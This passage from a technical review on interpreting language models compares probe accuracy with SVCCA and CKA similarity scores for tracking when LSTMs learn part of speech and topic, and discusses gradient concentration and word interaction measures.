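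A linear probe could label every word correctly in both cases, provided the directions that match are the ones that encode part of speech. The coarse part-of-speech scheme has 17 classes but needs only 16 directions, because a word that belongs to none of the first 16 classes must belong to the last. The second score is lower only because that tagger's layer also contains a lot of other activity.

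The same arithmetic can distort a training curve, because the divisor is the number of directions in the smaller truncated layer. If the language model's layer shrank from 100 retained directions to 40 but kept the 16 shared ones, its similarity to the second tagger would rise from 0.16 to 0.4, although it had learned nothing new about tags. A high score can also mislead. If a language model matched the 18 of the first tagger's 20 directions that track recent words but lacked the two that resolve ambiguous tags, it would score 0.9, and a linear probe might still fail on words with ambiguous tags.

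Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the difference in general terms. Let $z$ be a target with one value per word, such as 1 for nouns and 0 for everything else, minus its mean. Let $P_A$ be the matrix that projects a target onto the linear combinations of layer $A$'s units. A probe that uses linear regression explains this share of the target's variance:

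$$R^2_A(z) = \frac{z^\top P_A\, z}{z^\top z}$$

For two layers, $z^\top P_A P_B\, z$ measures how far the best predictions of $z$ from $A$ and from $B$ agree. Harvey and colleagues average this agreement over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top P_A P_B\, z\big] = \mathrm{tr}(P_A P_B) = \sum_i \rho_i^2$$

A probe tests one chosen target, while a similarity score averages over all possible targets, almost none of which correspond to a linguistic property. Mean squared canonical correlation, the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by the number of directions, is one such average. Linear CKA is another, but it penalises large readout weights, which favours high-variance directions. In two layers of 200 units, a perfect match in the 16 part-of-speech directions contributes only 16/200, or 0.08, to the mean squared canonical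 correlation.

The result applies to regression, not classifiers, and SVCCA differs slightly because it truncates the layers and does not square the correlations. But the result suggests a way to combine similarity scores with probes. Harvey and colleagues mention fixing the target $z$ in advance instead of averaging over targets. If $z$ were the noun labels, the formula would measure whether the language model and the tagger support the same predictions about which words are nouns.

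Two layers can contain the same information and still score close to zero. If $p$ and $q$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear probe can recover both from either $A = (10p,\, q)$ or $B = (p,\, 10q)$, but the linear CKA between $A$ and $B$ is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. SVCCA is 0 because $p$ accounts for just over 99% of the variance in $A$ and $q$ for just over 99% in $B$, so truncating to 99% of the variance keeps only $p$ from $A$ and only $q$ from $B$. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can come arbitrarily close to zero even for representations that support the same function. A low score against a tagger is therefore not evidence that the language model lacks the tag.

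### What a probe can learn by itself

High probe accuracy can also mislead, since some of it may come from the probe itself. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on LSTMs trained for various tasks and on an untrained LSTM with random weights. When the probes had about 50,000 tagged sentences to train on, the untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best language model on part of speech. With 1% of those sentences, it fell below every trained model and below the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with enough data, a probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. In support, they found that neighbouring words were easier to identify from the untrained LSTM's hidden states than from those of any trained model.

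Saphra and Lopez cite this work for the claim that random embeddings often outperform trained representations. This overstates the result, because the untrained LSTM did better than the trained one only at identifying neighbouring words, and did worse on tags. Saphra's thesis has later support for a related claim, from work she co-wrote with Pimentel and colleagues, which found that part-of-speech probes often do better with a random vector for each word type than with popular contextual representations. Trained vectors for related words, such as "philosophy" and "philosophical", lie close together, which makes it harder for a probe to learn a separate tag for each.

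Zhang and Bowman's result may explain the flat accuracy curves better than a general failure of probes does. If a probe with plenty of training data scores only about 3 points higher on a fully trained LSTM than on an untrained one, its accuracy can rise very little between the first epoch and the fiftieth. Saphra and Lopez had at least 665,000 tagged training words for each tag set. If they had trained the probes on 1% of those words, the curves might not have been flat.

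Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure memorisation. Their control task gives each word type a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cats" might always count as a preposition, for example. The only way to learn such labels is to memorise them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it for the first LSTM layer of ELMo, which combines a forward and a backward language model:

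| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the one with the large hidden layer can memorise far more. Saphra and Lopez's probe also had a hidden layer, so its accuracy may also partly reflect memorisation.

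Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise.

Selectivity therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, which complicates its use as a correction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real tags, although the study's other tests had suggested that the probe itself contributed little to its results. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*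 (2025), which applies them to part-of-speech tagging.

The dependence on the layer could be useful for following a model through training. If word identity becomes harder to decode as the language model trains, as Zhang and Bowman's comparison suggests, control accuracy should fall. Selectivity would then rise even if accuracy on the real tags stayed level.

Control tasks could also provide a stricter baseline for SVCCA. Saphra and Lopez shuffled their labels without regard to the words, so their control taggers could memorise arbitrary associations but had no fixed tag to learn for each word type. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word type a fixed random tag, so a tagger trained on it would have to identify each word but would not need grammar. If the language model were more similar to a real part-of-speech tagger than to this control tagger, word identity alone could not easily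 explain the difference.

### What it means to encode a property

Saphra and Lopez also prefer SVCCA because of an argument about the word "encode". On a purely informational view, a layer encodes part of speech if its hidden states determine the tags, however complicated the relationship. Saphra points out that hidden states generally preserve traces of the whole input, so a sufficiently flexible probe could succeed at any solvable task. On this view, even an untrained LSTM may encode part of speech, so there is little point in asking when a model learns it.

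On a structural view, the property must have a particular geometric form, for example one that a linear map can extract. This is easier to test but may be too strict, because the rest of the network might use a property that no linear map can extract. Saphra and Lopez argue that nonlinear probes fit neither view well. Their accuracy depends on their architecture, so it measures neither the total information in a layer nor how the layer organises it.

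"Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA" instead compares each layer with the corresponding layer of a network trained to predict tags. A probe without recurrence might fail to extract tags from the embedding layer but succeed on $h^1$, even if the embedding contains tag information. For example, the embedding of "live" might already mark it as a verb or an adjective, with the recurrent layer using context to resolve which. The probe processes one vector at a time, so it has no access to that context. A tagger's embedding layer also feeds a recurrent layer, so it is a fairer comparison.

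This is a good reason not to conclude too much from a probe's failure, but SVCCA also detects only linear relationships. Layers with the same role are often linearly similar in practice, but the evidence is mixed. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear CKA recovered consistent relationships between the layers of separately trained image networks and SVCCA did not.

Neither approach shows whether the model uses the property. Saphra and Lopez mention translation systems that often produced the wrong tense even though a probe found the correct one in their hidden states. A direction that a language model shares with a tagger could have just as little effect on its output. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that scores such as CKA concern what a linear readout can extract, and that their designers never meant them to show that two networks work in the same way.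 Saphra considers it essential to find out whether language models that are more similar to a tagger also model language better, which her experiments did not test.

The table compares the two methods as ways of studying a training run.

| | Probe accuracy | Similarity to a tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tag is decodable | Measures it for one type of classifier | Does not measure it directly |
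| Share of the layer involved | Does not measure it | Measures it as an average over directions |
| Effect of shared input | The probe can memorise words and their tags; a control task helps to reveal this | Shared input raises the score; a shuffled-label tagger shows by how much |
| Labelled text | Needed to train and score a probe at every checkpoint | Needed only to train the tagger |
| Use by the model | Does not show it | Does not show it |

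### Studies that combine probes with similarity

The work on BERT by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues shows most directly that flat accuracy and a changing representation can occur together. They examined 58 checkpoints from each of five training runs, which covered two million updates, and trained linear probes for nine properties, 2,610 probes in all. Besides accuracy, they measured how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels using the probe, including the cost of describing the probe itself:

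$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the probe's weights, $\beta$ is their distribution after training, and $\gamma$ is a prior distribution that favours weights of zero. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\gamma$. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary word-tag pairs has a long description, so memorisation increases the code length even when it raises accuracy. Part-of-speech probes scored above 60% even at step 0, before BERT was trained. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore report the code length at each checkpoint as a proportion of its value at step 0. For part of speech, it kept shrinking after accuracy levelled off, so the tags were becoming easier to extract.

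They also treated each probe's weights as a subspace of the hidden states and measured the angles between the subspaces from successive checkpoints. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthonormal bases for two such subspaces, the singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ are the cosines of the angles. Canonical correlations are also cosines of angles between subspaces, but they compare patterns of activity over words, while the probe angles compare directions among the model's units. The probes can therefore come from different datasets, which is not possible with SVCCA.

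The subspaces rotated by about 45° between checkpoints while accuracy was rising steeply, and still rotated by 5° to 20° at the end of training. *PolyPythias* repeated the analysis on Pythia and found angles of about 20° at the end, long after accuracy had stabilised for most properties. In both model families, the representation of a property kept changing while a probe's accuracy barely changed. Saphra and Lopez regarded this combination as a failure of the probe.

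The angles can also change when the model has barely changed, because a newly trained probe can use different directions that carry the same information. In Pythia, the angles roughly followed the learning rate and did not directly track accuracy. In the smallest model, small shifts late in training even coincided with worse scores. Subspaces from BERT models with different starting weights were more than 80° apart, but this does not mean that the models encode the properties in essentially different ways, because their units do not line up.

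Probe results differ from SVCCA results on the order of learning. In BERT, part of speech and topic both passed 90% of their final probe scores within about 10,000 updates, with no sign of the long delay for topic that Saphra and Lopez found. However, BERT reads the words on both sides of each position, and its topic labels were 20 online discussion groups instead of 100 Wikipedia articles. A probe can also identify a discussion group from a few telltale words, even if the model doesn't build up a summary of the text. The late rise of topic might still be specific to similarity scores, but settling that would require topic probes on an LSTM's early checkpoints.

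Other studies use probes and similarity scores for different purposes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 fully trained language models. It first uses a probe to find the layer at which the correctness of a model's answer becomes detectable. It then uses CKA to measure how similar the models are, separately for the layers before and after that point, with SVCCA as a check.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used probes and CKA to study semantic roles, or who did what to whom. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and tested whether each could find the words that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?". For each size, they compared an untrained model, a pre-trained model with its transformer layers frozen, and a pre-trained model with all its weights trainable. They scored each model by the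 overlap between its predicted answers and the correct ones.

| Model | Untrained | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (0.4 million transformer parameters) | 24.2% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| Largest (57 million) | 26.1% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

Pre-training thus gave the frozen models an advantage of 12 to 19 points. The untrained baseline is essential because it distinguishes what a classifier can extract from what the model learned in pre-training. The word embeddings could still adapt to the task in the frozen condition, so Griffiths and Musolesi added a stricter test with nearly all the embeddings fixed. Pre-training still had a significant benefit in the two largest models.

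During fine-tuning, CKA similarity to the pre-trained model stayed high in the early layers but fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers. The probes show that the models already had some knowledge of semantic roles before fine-tuning, so the drop does not mean that fine-tuning created all of it. The CKA curves cover only fine-tuning, so they do not show when during pre-training this knowledge appeared.

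To test whether the models relied on particular units, Griffiths and Musolesi disabled units that responded selectively to one semantic role, then fine-tuned the models. Disabling the time-expression units lowered scores on that role by 2.4 to 4.9 points at every model size. Disabling the agent units lowered agent scores in the two smaller models but raised them in the two larger ones, by 14.4 points in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run. Because they fine-tuned the models after disabling the units, the experiment tests whether a model needs those units to learn the question-answering task, not whether it uses semantic roles to predict words. For an LSTM, a closer test would remove the part-of-speech directions at each checkpoint and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word.

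## Tests of whether similarity scores measure what matters

Nobody knows the true similarity of two hidden layers, so researchers can't check a similarity score the way they check a probe against labelled words. Instead, they test scores on cases where they have independent reasons to expect a particular result. For example, corresponding layers of twin networks should match, and damage that ruins a layer should lower its similarity to the original.

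### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical image networks from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used similarity scores to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. They repeated the test on the 12 sublayers of ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, taking activations at four points within each sublayer. The table shows how often each score identified the correct layer.

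| Score | Image networks | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

Guessing would succeed about 11% of the time on the image networks and 8% on the transformers. SVCCA at its usual 99% threshold did no better than guessing on the image networks, and other thresholds did not help. On the transformers, it did about as well as CKA.

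Sample size is a likely reason. The first image layer has 16 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 units, and the training set has 50,000 images. Two unrelated layers of that size would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33 by chance. The transformer test used 75,804 tokens, and layers in such models usually have 512 or 1,024 units, so the chance value would be about 0.01.

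Saphra and Lopez's LSTM, with 200 units per layer and 191,000 test words, is closer to the transformers. Its similarity scores also passed a small version of the same test, since each layer was more similar to its counterpart in a second language model than to the other layers of its own model. The failure on images is therefore only weak evidence against the LSTM findings. But the test is easy with only three layers, and passing it with two language models does not guarantee passing it with a language model and a tagger, which have different tasks.

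Kornblith and colleagues' proof that CCA becomes uninformative when layers have at least as many units as there are examples is short. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activations of two layers with $p$ units on $n$ examples, both of rank $n$. Adding $p-n$ rows perpendicular to those of $X$ gives an invertible square matrix $X'$, and the same step turns $Y$ into $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible, and $XA = Y$. For any score $s$ that ignores invertible linear maps, and any third layer $Z$,

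$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z).$$

A trained layer and a table of random numbers would get the same score if each had a rank equal to its number of rows. This result does not apply to the LSTM, because a layer of 200 units has a rank of at most 200, far below the 191,000 rows. It would apply if someone averaged the hidden states over each of the 100 test articles, leaving 100 rows for 200 units.

### Scores and behaviour

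In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked whether similarity scores respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tested linear CKA, PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, but not SVCCA. The Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains after rotating one layer to fit another as closely as possible.

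The first test compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, separating the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model.

This does not affect the order in which LSTM layers settle, because all the checkpoints of a run share their starting weights. It matters more for the taggers, because each has its own random start, which could account for part of the gap between the part-of-speech and topic scores. But a tagger stays fixed while the language model trains, so its seed should affect the level of the curve more than when it rises. Training each tagger from several seeds would show how large the effect is.

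Ding and colleagues removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted the change as detectable once the altered layer differed more from the original than the last layers of two models trained from different seeds differed from each other. They also used a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any components were removed, and guessing would give 50%.

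| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The low-variance components evidently contained useful information. SVCCA discards the lowest-variance components before comparing representations, so it would miss any part-of-speech distinctions that an LSTM encodes there. A plateau in the LSTM's similarity to the tagger is therefore weaker evidence that the LSTM has finished learning part of speech.

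For a more systematic test, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference. They then correlated every other representation's distance from it with the difference in accuracy. Some of the rank correlations were:

| What varies between models | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
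| Seed and deleted components | Probe on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All three scores track behaviour well when the representations differ greatly but poorly when the differences are subtle. In the third row, models that did equally well on ordinary test sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60% accuracy on the misleading ones, and PWCCA predicted these differences best. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds therefore reflects real differences between models.

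*ReSi*, a larger benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), compares 24 similarity measures on six tests, using graph, language and image networks. The table below shows its results for BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, where 1 is a perfect result. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, and the others measure how well a score separates groups of models.

| Test | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
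|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| Tracks differences in predicted probabilities | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.48 |
| Separates models by how many training labels were random | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Separates models by reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Separates models by variations added to training data | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Ranks pairs of layers by their distance apart | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

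The random-label test is the closest to Saphra and Lopez's shuffled-label taggers. SVCCA did moderately well on it and much better than PWCCA, which gives some support to using SVCCA to compare part of speech and topic. PWCCA did far better at ranking layers. This favours the bottom-up order that Morcos and colleagues found with PWCCA over the slight lead of $h^2$ that Saphra and Lopez found with SVCCA. However, the benchmark compares the layers of finished models rather than checkpoints.

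Linear CKA ranked first across all the language tests, and Klabunde and colleagues recommend it or distance correlation for language models. But CKA ranked only eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. SVCCA did not stand out in any domain. The language models were all fine-tuned classifiers, and the ranking might be different for LSTMs in the middle of training.

### Changing the score without changing the function

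A similarity score can rank high on a benchmark and still be easy to manipulate. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image network with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its outputs the same while changing the CKA scores between its layers. Accuracy was 85.4% when they made the first and last layers similar, 85.5% when they made all the layers similar, and 85.4% when they made all the layers dissimilar. It was also 85.5% when they made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree.

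When Davari and colleagues examined the network whose layers they had made similar, they found that it had moved some images of one class far away from all the others. They had already proved that such a shift can change CKA drastically. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the rows of a centred layer moves further and further in one direction while the rest stay in place. The linear CKA between the original layer and the altered one approaches

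$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{r},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the moved rows before the shift, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of all the rows, and $r$ is the participation ratio. Moving a single row out of tens of thousands far enough brings CKA close to 0. A linear classifier can still separate the classes if the rows move in a suitable direction.

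An LSTM's hidden states can't move like this, because each entry stays between −1 and 1. Two hidden states of 200 units can be at most about 28 apart, too little for one word in 191,000 to have much influence. The embedding layer has no such limit, and every occurrence of a word has the same vector. "The" makes up about 6% of English text. If its vector had average length, the participation ratio were 50, and training moved only this vector very far, CKA would fall to about

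$$\frac{0.06}{0.94}\,\sqrt{50} = 0.45,$$

although no other word had changed.

A moderate shift changes the SVCCA score little because it affects only one of the many directions that SVCCA averages over. After an extreme shift, that direction holds over 99% of the variance and is the only one SVCCA keeps. The score then depends on how well the other layer separates "the" from other words, which is easy for any embedding layer. This weakness of CKA therefore doesn't explain why the LSTM's embeddings became less similar to the taggers', but it is a reason not to assume that CKA is an improvement for that layer.

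Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of three image networks, even though their filters looked completely different: one network was trained normally, one was trained on random labels, and one was not trained at all. So low layers can have high similarity scores without any shared learning. This weakens the idea that the LSTM's embeddings began close to the taggers' because both had learned the same easy properties of words.

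Davari and colleagues did not aim to discredit CKA or the studies that use it. They note that many applications may never involve these problematic changes, and they urge caution especially when the training procedure is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled. Saphra and Lopez trained their own model with an ordinary objective that did not reward particular similarity scores.

### Architecture and training objective

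The score between a language model and a tagger could also reflect their architecture more than their tasks. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared layers of ELMo, BERT, GPT and XLNet models on Penn Treebank text in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, using SVCCA, PWCCA, linear CKA and scores for single units. Models from the same family were the most similar, while those from different families had fairly similar representations but very different individual units.

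A version of ELMo that uses transformer layers instead of LSTMs helps to separate the effect of architecture from that of training objective. Like the other ELMo models, it was trained to predict words from left to right and from right to left. It resembled those models and GPT more than BERT or XLNet, so the objective matters a great deal. Families also differed in their training data, which could explain some of the similarity within them. But even untrained GPT-2 and XLNet models were more similar within a family than between families, so some of that similarity must come from the architecture alone.

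*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that both SVCCA and CKA grouped small recurrent networks by their type of recurrent unit on each of three tasks.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their results support Saphra and Lopez's decision to use taggers with an architecture like the language model's. If the taggers had been transformers, a low score might have been weak evidence about part of speech. But a shared architecture also produces similarity by itself, so the shuffled-label taggers are essential. This design helps the comparison between part of speech and topic, because all the taggers are LSTMs and differ only in their labels and training text.

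Wu and colleagues also tried averaging only the highest canonical correlations instead of all of them and noticed no major differences. This is mildly reassuring about Saphra and Lopez's results, which depend on an unstated number of top directions. Wu and colleagues also found that lower layers were more similar across models and suggest that faster convergence could explain this. That explanation fits the usual order, in which lower layers converge first, but they did not test it because they did not follow models through training.

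### Sample size, bias and significance

Recent work on estimating similarity suggests that the LSTM studies probably used enough test words. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images. Saphra and Lopez used 19 times as many words, although neighbouring words in a text are not independent.

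With fewer examples, ordinary CKA can rise even when representations are no more similar. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that the score increased after adding random noise to a representation or shuffling its rows so that they no longer corresponded to the other model's, and used a debiased version instead. Debiasing can make the score too low when researchers record only some of a network's units, as neuroscientists must. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular corrected estimator can then be arbitrarily low even if the full representations match perfectly.

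Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA is free of bias when both inputs and units are samples. They propose a related distance $D$ that does have an unbiased estimator. Its variance is at most a constant times

$$D^2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac1M + \frac1{N_X} + \frac1{N_Y},$$

for $M$ inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ units. For 191,000 words and two layers of 200 units, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.01, and nearly all of it comes from the units. If the aim is only to describe one trained LSTM, this hardly matters, since its 200 units are the whole layer. If the units stand for what other LSTMs of the same design would learn, more test text would barely improve the estimate.

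Reporting only the highest score from many pairs of layers also inflates similarity. Gröger and colleagues show that this makes deeper networks appear more similar, even if they are unrelated. Saphra and Lopez decided in advance which layers to compare, so this problem does not affect their comparison of part of speech and topic.

Gröger and colleagues also use their row shuffles to test significance, by counting how many of $K$ shuffles score at least as high as the original pairing:

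$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge \text{original score}\}}{K+1}$$

The smallest possible p-value with 200 shuffles is about 0.005. An LSTM language model would probably pass this test against any tagger, because both represent the current word. Passing would show that the two layers are related, but not that part of speech is the reason.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

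Similarity scores can also be high when models arrive at different answers. On the 800 reasoning problems in *Convergence Without Understanding*, CKA between models averaged 0.875 before the layer where a probe could first detect whether an answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it. Models were slightly more similar on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

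The study also tested whether models used the information they shared. A probe that learned to predict one model's correctness was 66% accurate on other models, and removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little shared information about correctness to begin with. The hard and easy groups contained only about 200 problems each, fewer than the number of units in a layer, which can inflate ordinary CKA.

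Its control experiment is more relevant to LSTMs. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so training made the models less alike. This supports the simpler explanation for the decline in the LSTM's embedding similarity, that networks reading the same text start out alike and diverge as they adapt to their tasks. The evidence is indirect because the models were transformers and the comparison did not use their embedding layers.

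The study does not challenge the results on when the language model learns part of speech and topic. But it weakens any claim, based on similar hidden states, that a language model uses part of speech in the same way as a tagger.

### Baselines and relative curves

A common way to defend similarity scores is to interpret changes in them instead of their absolute values. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) does this when comparing layers of different types, because CKA can underestimate their similarity. For the LSTM, the tagger, the test words and both architectures stay the same at every checkpoint, so any bias they cause affects the whole curve. The shuffled-label taggers provide a lower reference point, and the second language model provides an upper one. These precautions answer most objections about absolute scores.

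Davari and colleagues also recommend using several measures. The evidence that lower layers settle first comes from several measures, since Morcos and colleagues found the same order with PWCCA and two simpler distances. Saphra and Lopez's comparisons with taggers use only SVCCA.

Relative curves do not remove a bias that changes during training. SVCCA could introduce such a bias for topic but not for part of speech, because it divides by the number of directions retained in the smaller truncated layer. For example, the part-of-speech tagger might retain 20 directions and the topic tagger 100. Such a difference is plausible because the taggers have 17 and 100 classes, and Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of two image classifiers shared about ten main directions, one for each class.

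Suppose also that the language model retains 60 directions early in training and 40 later, and always matches 10 of the part-of-speech tagger's directions and 12 of the topic tagger's.

| Tagger | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Topic | 12/60 = 0.20 | 12/40 = 0.30 |

Similarity to the part-of-speech tagger stays level while similarity to the topic tagger rises by half, even though the language model has learned nothing new about parts of speech or topic. A shuffled-topic tagger that also retained 100 directions would show a similar rise, so the gap between the real and shuffled curves is more informative than the real curve alone. Saphra and Lopez would avoid this problem by averaging over the same fixed number of top directions for every tagger and checkpoint. Otherwise, one could check the number of directions retained at each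 checkpoint to see whether truncation contributed to the late rise in topic similarity.

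## Controlled training experiments on why local structure comes first

The similarity curves suggest that an LSTM language model learns part of speech before topic, but they don't show why. Saphra and Lopez looked for an explanation in the model's gradients, then trained LSTMs on artificial text in which they controlled how familiar the short patterns were. Other researchers have since run related experiments on transformers, using artificial grammars.

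### Gradient concentration

For each word in the training text, the loss produces a gradient with one entry per unit, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in that unit. In their 2018 workshop paper, Saphra and Lopez measured how concentrated this gradient is:

$$c(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_1}$$

The ratio is the square root of the sum of squared entries divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if one unit has the whole gradient and $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, if 200 units share it equally. A concentrated gradient mostly changes the weights around a few units.

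Saphra and Lopez measured the concentration of the gradient passing from the output layer back to the recurrent layers, and averaged it for each target word (the word the model should have predicted). They then correlated this average with the word's frequency. The correlation grew during training, so common words increasingly had more concentrated gradients than rare ones.

The trend differed between closed-class words, such as pronouns and prepositions, and open-class words, such as nouns and verbs. Open classes readily gain new members, and closed classes rarely do. Frequent closed-class words had highly concentrated gradients early on, and their correlation soon levelled off, while the correlation for open-class words kept rising.

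Saphra and Lopez connect this with the order in which the model learns syntax and topic. A closed-class word like "the" clearly signals the grammatical structure around it, so they suggest that closed classes shape the network while it learns syntax. Open classes contain far more words, including ambiguous ones such as "report". These classes are weaker signals of syntax but more useful for identifying a topic, which would explain why their influence keeps growing.

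Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, controlled for word frequency, because closed-class words are also the most common. They compared 120 words from each group with similar average frequencies, and gradients were still more concentrated for the closed-class words. They also found that the total size of the gradient was almost unrelated to frequency, with a correlation no stronger than −0.1. Common words would have had smaller gradients if the model were simply more confident about them.

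The form of the gradient gives another reason to doubt the confidence explanation. If $W_v$ is the output layer's weight vector for word $v$, $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $w$ is the target, then the gradient at $h^2$ is

$$\sum_v p_v W_v - W_w = \sum_{v \ne w} p_v\,(W_v - W_w).$$

If the model becomes more confident in $w$ and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the whole gradient shrinks but its concentration stays the same. A concentrated gradient means the target's output vector differs from those of competing words in only a few units. The measure therefore depends heavily on how the output layer separates words, as well as on what the recurrent layers have learned.

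The link to topic is an interpretation of these curves. The 2019 paper does not mention topic and gives the more modest explanation that open classes matter for predicting specific words. Choosing "house" over "garden" may not require any knowledge of the article. Open-class words are also numerous and mostly rarer, so the model trains on fewer examples of each and might need longer to learn them regardless of their role.

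### Measuring how words combine

To study how an LSTM builds long patterns, Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured how much the contribution of one word depends on another. Their measure builds on contextual decomposition (Murdoch et al., 2018), which splits an LSTM's hidden state into the part that comes from a chosen set of words and a remainder that includes any interaction between those words and the other words.

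Let $h^t_A$ be the part that comes from the words in $A$ alone, $h^t_B$ the part from $B$ alone, and $h^t_{A\cup B}$ the part from both sets together. Decompositional interdependence is

$$\mathrm{DI}^t(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h^t_{A\cup B} - (h^t_A + h^t_B)\rVert_2}{\lVert h^t_{A\cup B}\rVert_2}.$$

It is 0 if the two contributions simply add up. Saphra and Lopez compute it at the later of the two words or phrases, before the information fades.

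Interactions arise because an LSTM multiplies its gates by its content. Consider a single unit that computes an input gate times candidate content, ignoring the other steps. If $A$ contributes $i_A$ to the gate and $g_A$ to the content, and $B$ contributes $i_B$ and $g_B$, the joint contribution is

$$(i_A+i_B)(g_A+g_B) = i_A g_A + i_B g_B + (i_A g_B + i_B g_A).$$

The final bracket is the interaction between $A$ and $B$. If $A$ only opens the gate and $B$ only supplies the content, neither contributes anything alone, so the interdependence is 1. If all four terms are 0.5, the interdependence is 0.5.

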